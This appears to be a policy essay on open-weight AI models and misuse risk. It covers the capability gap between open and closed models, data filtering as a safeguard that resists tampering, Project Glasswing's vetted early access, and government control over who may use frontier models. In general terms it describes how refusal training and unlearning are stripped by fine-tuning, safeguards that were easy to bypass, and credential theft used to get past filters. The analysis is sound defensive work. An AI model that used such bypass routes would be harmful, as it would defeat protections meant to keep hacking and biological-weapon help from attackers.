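| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates from April to July put the gap at four to eight months. They differ partly because of timing, since the gap widens every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is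 probably closer to what users would notice.

The gap between open and closed models has shrunk over the longer term. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's October figure is at the top of the July range, so there is no sign that the hacking gap narrowed further over the summer. AISI had warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

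These figures cover only models the testers could use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Building safeguards that survive tampering

If the safeguards inside a model's weights could withstand attempts to remove them, a property called tamper resistance, a developer could publish the weights without giving up all protection against misuse. Refusal training provides very little tamper resistance, because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model and an attacker only has to bring it out. Some researchers have tried to erase the knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Unlearning often hides the knowledge more than it removes it, and a modest amount of fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

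Another approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. They proceeded as follows:

1. They screened the training documents for material about dangerous biology. A quick automatic check let most documents through and sent the suspicious ones to a classifier for a closer look.
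2. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on the filtered data. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total computing effort.
3. They tested the models on questions about dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects. The filtered models did far worse on the dangerous questions, with no observed loss elsewhere.
4. They attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on texts about biological threats.

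The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what the existing methods that developers apply after training could withstand. An attacker has to find a large body of dangerous texts to teach a filtered model a subject it never learned, but only has to train a model that relies on refusals to stop refusing.

Filtering suits biology because much of the danger lies in specialised facts, such as how a particular pathogen behaves, and those facts appear in a fairly small share of documents. Removing them does little harm to a general model. Filtering suits hacking less well, because a model that can read code, find an error and fix it has most of the skill needed to exploit it. In Epoch's Firefox test, that overlap led to working attacks. Filtering out everything useful to a hacker would remove much of what makes the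 model good at programming, which is one of the main reasons people want it.

Even in biology, filtering has gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right papers can get help understanding them. Stronger models may work out some of the missing facts by reasoning. The test models had fewer than a hundredth of the parameters of Mistral's Large 4, and the result may not hold at that size. Filtering would also make a model less useful to vaccine researchers who work with dangerous pathogens. It does nothing about models that companies have already published, and a company that wants its model to know everything can skip it.

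A more recent idea is modular training. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned work on it by AE Studio and Anthropic as a possibly promising way to make open weights safer. In related research, called gradient routing, developers steer what a model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network, which they can delete before publishing the rest. The developer could then release the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted biologists. That would solve the vaccine researcher's problem, but the researcher would again depend on the developer for access.

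### The dispute of July 2026

The US government had considered restricting open weights before. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA wanted officials to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide such evidence, but Zhang points out that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when the evidence warrants action.

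The question came up again when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and the model came close to American ones in performance. Within days, the Trump administration was reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on companies that stole from American ones by distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were meanwhile warning Washington about the risks of powerful open weights, and noted that both stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open competitors.

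On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face replied with an open letter. None of them then sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google signed within days, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that one company would miss. It adds that closed models can also be breached and misused, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The letter asks the government to give start-ups and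 researchers more computing power, avoid premature restrictions, and treat unlawful copying separately from ordinary distillation.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused to sign the letter. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless against misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones launching cyberattacks or biological attacks. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help somebody quickly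 turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Critics didn't accept that this was different from a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick argued that distillation is a form of learning from observed results, and that Anthropic was badly placed to complain about it after building a library of pirated books to train its own models. Masnick also doubted that Moonshot could have copied Fable 5 in the short time it had been available. The distillation traffic that Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot supports Anthropic's general complaint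 about copying but doesn't show how much of Kimi K3 came from Fable 5.

Masnick has a point about the effect of the proposals. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so limits on their chips and on distillation would slow the supply of open weights even if no rule mentioned open weights. Compulsory testing would also burden open models more if the tests counted safeguards, because a company that hosts a model can add monitoring and one that publishes the weights cannot. But that heavier burden would reflect a real difference in risk. Z.ai similarly concludes in its own framework with Concordia AI that open models need stricter limits before release because nobody can add protections afterwards.

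Both sides had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, so it gains from every open release, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, gains from having fewer free competitors. These motives don't settle whether open weights help defenders or attackers more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He told The Next Web for *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Firefox exploits support Papadatos's view for software that users update slowly, while Delangue's argument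 is stronger where one organisation can find and repair a flaw for everybody.

Gomes had warned in April that a ban could move the danger instead of reducing it. People who lost legal access would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled hardware or providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, where nobody could observe them. Gomes pointed to the black market in chips, where one network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The argument is convincing for businesses and researchers who would prefer to obey the law. It matters less for deliberate attackers, who already avoid observation, and it doesn't apply to a developer that decides on its own to hold back a dangerous model.

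According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, even though these are the ones nobody can correct after release. The compulsory tests Amodei proposes would cover open models, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. He accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons because they threaten China too.

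## Can early access for vetted users serve both aims?

A developer that wants neither to publish a dangerous model nor to lock it away can give it to defenders first and to everyone else later. For example, a browser maker might get several months with a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and fix its browser before criminals have anything comparable. During those months the provider keeps all three controls and also picks the users, so early access initially concentrates power. Its supporters count on this being temporary, because once defenders have prepared, the provider has no safety reason to keep other people out. Early access can therefore serve both aims only if defenders use the time well and somebody eventually lets everyone else in.

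### Buying time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls such a head start an adaptation buffer. Toner bases the argument on two trends. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached quickly gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

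A government can track who leads in AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a given ability, such as help with hacking a power grid, away from terrorists gets harder over time, because more people can afford it every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep an AI ability scarce forever would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

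Toner would instead treat the lag between the best models and the widely available ones as a buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widespread. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release. Researchers can also lengthen it, without restricting anyone, by spotting the danger sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

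People should use the time for more than applying the new model to the problem. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of power and water systems, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though Toner warns that they are only a sketch.

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account. They distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from societal adaptation, which reduces the harm from an ability that has already spread. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building flood defences. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can hide its employees' contact details, which makes the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can train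 staff to recognise such emails, so fewer attempts succeed (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, which makes stolen files less useful to whoever buys them (remedy).

Few of these measures require anyone's permission, and the more of them a society has, the less depends on who controls a particular model. Early access combines restriction with defence, because the provider limits who gets the ability and the people it admits use that ability for defence.

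Early access serves both aims only if defenders use the delay. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies adapt partly on their own but usually need deliberate effort, such as speed limits and road safety campaigns. Toner thinks that making the most of the buffer would take several ambitious projects at once, and admits that they might fail. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer before anyone noticed it. When Toner was writing, a capability that needed a world-class cluster often took a couple of years to reach a good gaming computer, but Epoch AI later found that this took less than a year. If defenders waste the delay, attackers get the capability anyway, and the restriction will only have given a few organisations sole use of it for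 a while.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had done most of the work without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a computer remotely. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

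A criminal could use the same skill to break in, and Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to block the criminal while helping the repairer, so it decided against general release. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone.

Anthropic chose the first users itself. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

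On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by stating that a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. On 12 June, the US government's export controls interrupted the programme.

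Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that most of the project's partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and that the partners had found more than 10,000 in total. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The best evidence that the restricted model, Mythos Preview, made a difference comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing it. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, a generally available model.

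Repairing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, the work had reached this point:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
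| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 without a full check because the maintainers asked it to. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. They were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports.

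If the unchecked flaws prove serious at the same rate as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found about 3,900 serious flaws in this software. At the pace of 75 patches in the 45 days since the launch, fixing them all would take more than six years. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Anthropic had only begun reporting the flaws, expected many more patches soon and was probably missing some that maintainers had made quietly. But it shows that the model had moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them, as Anthropic acknowledged.

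Businesses did better with their own code, which they could change without a volunteer's agreement. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did this without Mythos Preview, so part of the preparation could go ahead with models that anybody could buy.

### A head start that is too short

Suppose a company gets early access to a model that immediately finds 600 serious flaws in its operating system. The company can repair 4 a day, and customers take 30 days to install each repair. On day 120, a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and attackers start looking for the same flaws.

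By then the company has repaired 480 flaws, but customers have installed only the repairs from the first 90 days. That protects them against 360 flaws (4 × 90) and leaves 240 open to attack. Some changes would help much more than others:

| Change | Flaws still open on day 120, or on the new release date |
|---|---|
| No change | 240 |
| Customers install repairs in 10 days | 160 |
| The rival releases its model on day 150 | 120 |
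| The company repairs 8 flaws a day | 0 |
| The rival releases its model on day 30 | 600 |

With a 30-day head start, no repair reaches customers before attackers get the model. A 120-day head start is still too short, because the last repair reaches customers on day 180, but it helps. Attackers then have 60 days to exploit a shrinking number of flaws, instead of the 180 days they would have if everyone had received the model at once. Giving the company a model that finds even more flaws would only lengthen the queue of repairs.

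The 120 flaws that the company has fixed but customers have not yet patched are especially dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where to look, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test. Even at Mozilla, one of the programme's clearest successes, early access had not removed the delay between writing a fix and delivering it.

The actual head start ended in stages. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began, and by 5 May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it as matching Mythos Preview's abilities. Attackers still couldn't use those abilities freely, because OpenAI hosted the model and applied its own safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 behind classifiers on 9 June. The head start over determined attackers ended about five months after Glasswing began, with the release of GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model whose safeguards were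 easy to get past.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came from only one company, but it arrived less than three months later, so defenders who had planned around the forecast would have been late.

### Who counts as a defender

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale and limited only what the model would do for unvetted users, whereas Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Under OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, approved defenders meet fewer refusals in security work. On 7 May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI then built a wider security initiative, Daybreak, around these levels of access. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described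 the initiative as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated.

OpenAI now calls its vetting programme Daybreak Access. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, and covers authorised defensive work. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, trustworthiness, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider security community, as well as the risks. In its Codex programming app, approved users turn on reduced refusals for a particular request. This limits the damage if somebody steals an account used for ordinary work, unless the thief knows how to turn them on.

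Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which security teams apply for according to the work they do, and transferred Glasswing's members to the Specialized Access tier. Google also restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model in September. By then, all three companies had limited a model, or some of its abilities, to selected users.

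An application process is fairer than an invitation list because it lets in people the provider hasn't heard of, but it only helps those who apply before they need access. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. A hospital that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night can't wait for a reviewer to assess its ability to strengthen the security community.

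Vetted access also leaks, and leaks become more likely as the list of approved users grows. If each approved organisation had a 1 per cent chance each year of letting an outsider use its access, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, when the list was at its shortest. A leaked account is far less serious than a leaked copy of the weights, because the provider can shut off the account. Still, Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. With a list that long, vetting would exclude known criminals and careless applicants, but nobody could rely on it to keep the ability secret.

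### From company lists to a government list

Neither company consulted its users about whom to admit, but an organisation that one turned down could apply to the other. That changed, at least in part, when the US government began to take an interest in the lists.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualified, the developer could let the government preview it for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get it next. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

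The government is therefore the first vetted user and also advises on who comes next. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, but industry representatives complained that this would slow their releases.

The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. It includes the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War, open-source partners and operators of critical infrastructure. They confirm which reports are real, decide which repairs are most urgent, and divide the scanning so that teams don't hunt for the same flaws. This is a sensible response to the queue that Glasswing created, and the official announcement contained nothing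 about choosing who may use a model.

On 17 July, however, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, summarised the change as requiring government approval of the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists. Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, linked the approvals to Gold Eagle, which it described as a central body that would have to sign off before companies brought partners into a launch.

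The White House denied that it approves companies' releases. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Both this statement and CNBC's report could be true. A company might be free to decide when and how widely to release a model, while officials still expect to clear the names of those who get it early. "Scope" might include the names, but the official didn't say so.

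Officials had already placed limits on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which gives CNBC's account some support. According to reporting collected by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration approved. These cases show that a voluntary scheme can work much like a compulsory one when the official making the request has recently shut down a competitor's product, though they don't prove that every list needs approval.

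Government selection has some advantages. Officials, unlike Anthropic, can see classified intelligence about which systems hostile states are attacking. They have no commercial reason to favour Anthropic's best customers, and voters can eventually replace the people who appoint them. But these advantages don't help much if nobody knows the criteria. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after prizes in corporate America, even though companies were confused about it.

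A rejected company also has little recourse. Like most executive orders, this one states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. And if all American developers have to use the same list, applying to another developer no longer helps.

A government that draws up the list must also decide whose defenders come first. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, although Glasswing's planned foreign expansion was continuing. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A country that protects its own power stations first is using an adaptation buffer as intended. But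 British and American hospitals run much of the same software, and the UK's AI Security Institute had provided some of the best independent evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. Keeping testers out gains little time and removes a check on the developers' claims.

### Do the already powerful gain most?

Anthropic gave its best model first to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world. Cisco and Cloudflare worked with the restricted models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Several launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so small competitors had to sell against firms that had months of practice with a tool the competitors couldn't buy. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned that the undefined criteria for trusted partners were a significant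 competitive issue, particularly for businesses that rely on adopting technology early.

Anthropic replies that these companies' software protects everyone. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a shop owner who has never heard of Mythos Preview is safer as soon as the update arrives. Giving the shop owner early access instead would achieve almost nothing, because the owner can't repair Windows. The reply is right for software that many people share, and it follows that partners should be chosen by how many people an attack would hurt.

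The reply is weaker for other benefits. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which helped the bank and its customer but not customers of banks outside the programme. The model was also better at programming than any Anthropic had built before, and a partner's staff would have learned how to work with such a system whatever task they used it for. The reply also assumes that users can install the fixes. A large company has staff to do this within days, while a small clinic may run an old version for months.

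Anthropic's spending was uneven too. It promised up to $100 million in free use of a tool that finds flaws, and $4 million in donations to organisations that support the people who have to fix them in open-source software. The real gap is smaller, since free use costs Anthropic less than its list price. But volunteers who had to ask for fewer bug reports would probably have gained more from paid help than from a better model.

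Anthropic can choose its partners and still tie their access to the public benefit that justifies it. Partners would use the model only on software that others depend on, share what they learn, and lose access when the work is done. Anthropic partly did this in Glasswing by limiting partners to defensive security work and expecting them to share information as far as they could. In the executive order, Trump also told officials to make defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Organisations like these benefit least when a richer company's engineers learn to use a new model.

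The larger worry about power concerns whoever chooses the users. Anthropic expanded its list from about 50 organisations to about 200 without giving any of them a say in who was added next. A longer list spreads a model's benefits, but the provider, or the government behind it, can still remove any organisation from it. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff have the unrestricted model while everyone else waits, and such exclusive access is one way a small group could seize power.

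### When the restriction ends

Early access for vetted users that never ends is a monopoly, even if there is a good reason for it. The rule for ending early access therefore matters as much as the rule for who gets it.

The simplest rule is to end restricted access on a fixed date. By long-standing convention, security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The deadline gives the software's maker a reason to hurry and prevents it from keeping an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely. A developer could similarly promise to open a model on a particular day. Nobody could then extend the restriction to please a favoured partner, and excluded users could plan. The drawback is that the date might arrive before people are ready. In the operating-system example, 120 days would have left 240 flaws open. The date would also have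 to depend on the danger, since a software maker can ship a patch in weeks but a new vaccine takes far longer.

A rival's release can also end the restriction in practice. No official has to make a judgement, and it stops one developer from withholding an ability that customers can get elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer set the timetable for everyone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the wait would usually be short. Anthropic didn't follow this rule in April, when it kept Mythos Preview restricted after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

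A rival's hosted model with good safeguards doesn't give attackers dangerous capabilities, so a company can reasonably keep its own less protected model closed. But once an equally dangerous model is available with open weights, attackers have it. Continuing to refuse ordinary security staff the hosted model then only sends them to the open-weight one, as happened to Hugging Face.

Anthropic's stated rule is to restrict access until its safeguards are ready. This rule comes closest to the original reason for the restriction, and it allows general release without leaving attackers free to use a model's dangerous abilities. It also leaves the decision to the company. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release a model of the Mythos class. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 with classifiers that it considered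 strong enough. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a last round of testing that went well, and the later red-team results were good. But an outsider reading the 2 June statement could not have predicted the release a week later, and Anthropic could also keep a restriction in place for years on its own authority.

Anthropic applied this rule in the other direction in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage but treats the pause as part of a six-week delay that Amodei announced at the same time. The two decisions are separate. The six-week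 delay applies to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, and Amodei wanted it mainly to protect that model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The pause on general release has no announced end date.

The pause costs Anthropic sales, which makes it more believable than a promise to be careful. But it is hard to check because Anthropic hasn't published the standard that its classifiers failed to reach. Customers can't tell how long they will wait, and competitors can't tell whether their own classifiers would pass. An independent tester could answer both questions. Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access similar to its own employees', although Anthropic still makes the decision.

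The head start is meant to give defenders time to repair their software, but none of these rules, whether based on a date, a rival's release or a classifier's score, measures whether they have. Anthropic's count of 530 reported flaws and 75 patches does, and publishing such a count doesn't tell attackers where the flaws are. A developer could set a date and allow itself to postpone it only if it published how many known serious flaws remained open and how fast that number was falling. If the number had stopped falling, waiting longer would protect nobody, and the money would be better spent on the maintainers.

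## Can the controls be kept without one party holding them all?

Early access changes who may use a model but leaves the three controls with the provider, or with a government behind it. Publishing the weights gives the controls up. Researchers and companies have also proposed designs in which the model stays hosted, so that somebody can still stop an attacker, but the provider no longer does everything alone. Four such designs divide the controls differently:

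| Design | Who can revoke access | Who can monitor use | Who can update the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body sets the rules | The provider, subject to appeal | The provider, subject to audit | The provider, within the body's rules |
| Users prove facts about themselves | The provider | The provider | The provider, which can make exceptions for proven facts |
| Requests run in sealed hardware | The provider | Software in the sealed machine, which sends out limited alerts | The provider, but users can detect a change |
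| Several parties hold the weights or keys | An agreed number of keyholders | Whoever the parties choose | An agreed number of keyholders |

### An outside body that sets the rules

The simplest change lets the provider go on running the model but has somebody else decide who may use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers:

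- Tier 1, AI for Learning, covers deliberately limited models for students and the public. Developers can publish the weights, and people can use the models anonymously.
- Tier 2, AI for Exploration, covers stronger models for researchers and businesses. Identity checks and monitoring increase with the model's ability.
- Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations get access, through a service that logs what they do and can cut them off.

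To place a system in a tier, the developer declares its purpose and submits evidence of its safety. The regulator rates it on four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes in the highest tier it receives on any scale. Suppose a homework tutor rates Tier 1 for capability, consequences and use. If it can act for hours without asking anyone, its autonomy pushes it towards Tier 3, and the developer can't avoid this by calling the tutor educational.

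The scheme would limit the provider's freedom to judge its own safeguards. In November, Anthropic decided on its own that its classifiers weren't good enough for new general releases. Toh and Jain propose that an independent evaluation body certify such judgements against published tests.

However, the scheme limits how much access a provider may give but doesn't limit how much it may refuse. Toh and Jain measure the breadth of access with a number, X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). X must not exceed a limit, B, which falls as the model becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential. A provider can turn away every customer it dislikes and still keep X below B. Toh and Jain write that a system meeting its tier's safety requirements gets the broadest access the tier allows, but they give no individual user a right to it. To reduce the provider's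 discretion over customers, the body would also need to set a minimum, such as requiring the provider to serve everyone who qualifies for the tier.

It would also need to hear appeals, for which Toh and Jain describe no process. Bans could still take effect immediately, so the main difficulty is the number of cases. About 356,000 of the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 did not succeed. Reviewing all of them, at half an hour each, would have taken an outside body 178,000 hours, or about 200 full-time staff for those six months, for one provider. The body would probably have to concentrate on appeals from people and businesses that depend on the service.

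The scheme gives up little misuse prevention as long as the provider can still act first. Its main drawback is delay, because Toh and Jain would provisionally place a system in the next tier up until its developer supplied the missing safety evidence, so a slow regulator would keep legitimate users out. They admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, a concentration that a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers would reduce but not remove. They also accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless.

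The regulator becomes the new weak point, because a person it puts in the wrong tier can't go elsewhere, as they could try OpenAI if Anthropic refused them. Toh and Jain expect national AI safety institutes to run the tiers. The American one, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administered the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June. The same department could then write the access rules, apply them and order exceptions. Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a court that can overrule the regulator would reduce the danger, but a tier system does not include these by default.

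Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet but can't compel anyone to adopt them. A similar AI body would be hard to abuse, but a developer determined to publish dangerous weights could ignore it. If governments enforced its decisions, users would again depend on those governments.

Nobody has built the whole scheme, but the European Union has part of it. OpenMined explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, demand documents, require corrections and fine providers. Those powers govern what developers do, but developers still choose their own customers. The American list of trusted partners comes closer to outside control over access, but its criteria are secret.

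### Users who can prove who they are

OpenMined proposed that customers in Hugging Face's position attach proof to their requests, so that a filter could make a narrow exception for them. It calls checking this proof "input verification."

One way to do this uses digital signatures, which let anyone check who produced a file and whether it has changed since:

1. Before any emergency, an organisation that the provider trusts confirms that Hugging Face controls certain servers and issues credentials to its security team.
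2. The servers sign their logs as they write them.
3. After a break-in, the team sends the signed logs to the model, with its credentials and a statement of purpose.
4. The provider's software checks the signatures and relaxes the filter for this task only. The model may explain the attack code in the logs, for example, but still may not write a new exploit.

Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests containing attack code, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. If 90 per cent of the defenders have valid credentials and one attacker has stolen some, an exception for credential holders lets through 891 defenders and one attacker. The provider could accept that result if the exception covered only log analysis, but perhaps not if it covered writing exploits. The 99 defenders still blocked would probably include many small organisations that had never heard of the credential scheme.

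Signatures can prove identity and origin much better than purpose. A criminal could register a company, attack the company's own server and sign the resulting logs, and every signature would be valid. The provider would then have to rely on the exception being narrow. Credentials are also least reliable during a break-in, because the intruder may have stolen them. The signing keys therefore need to be kept somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a separate device.

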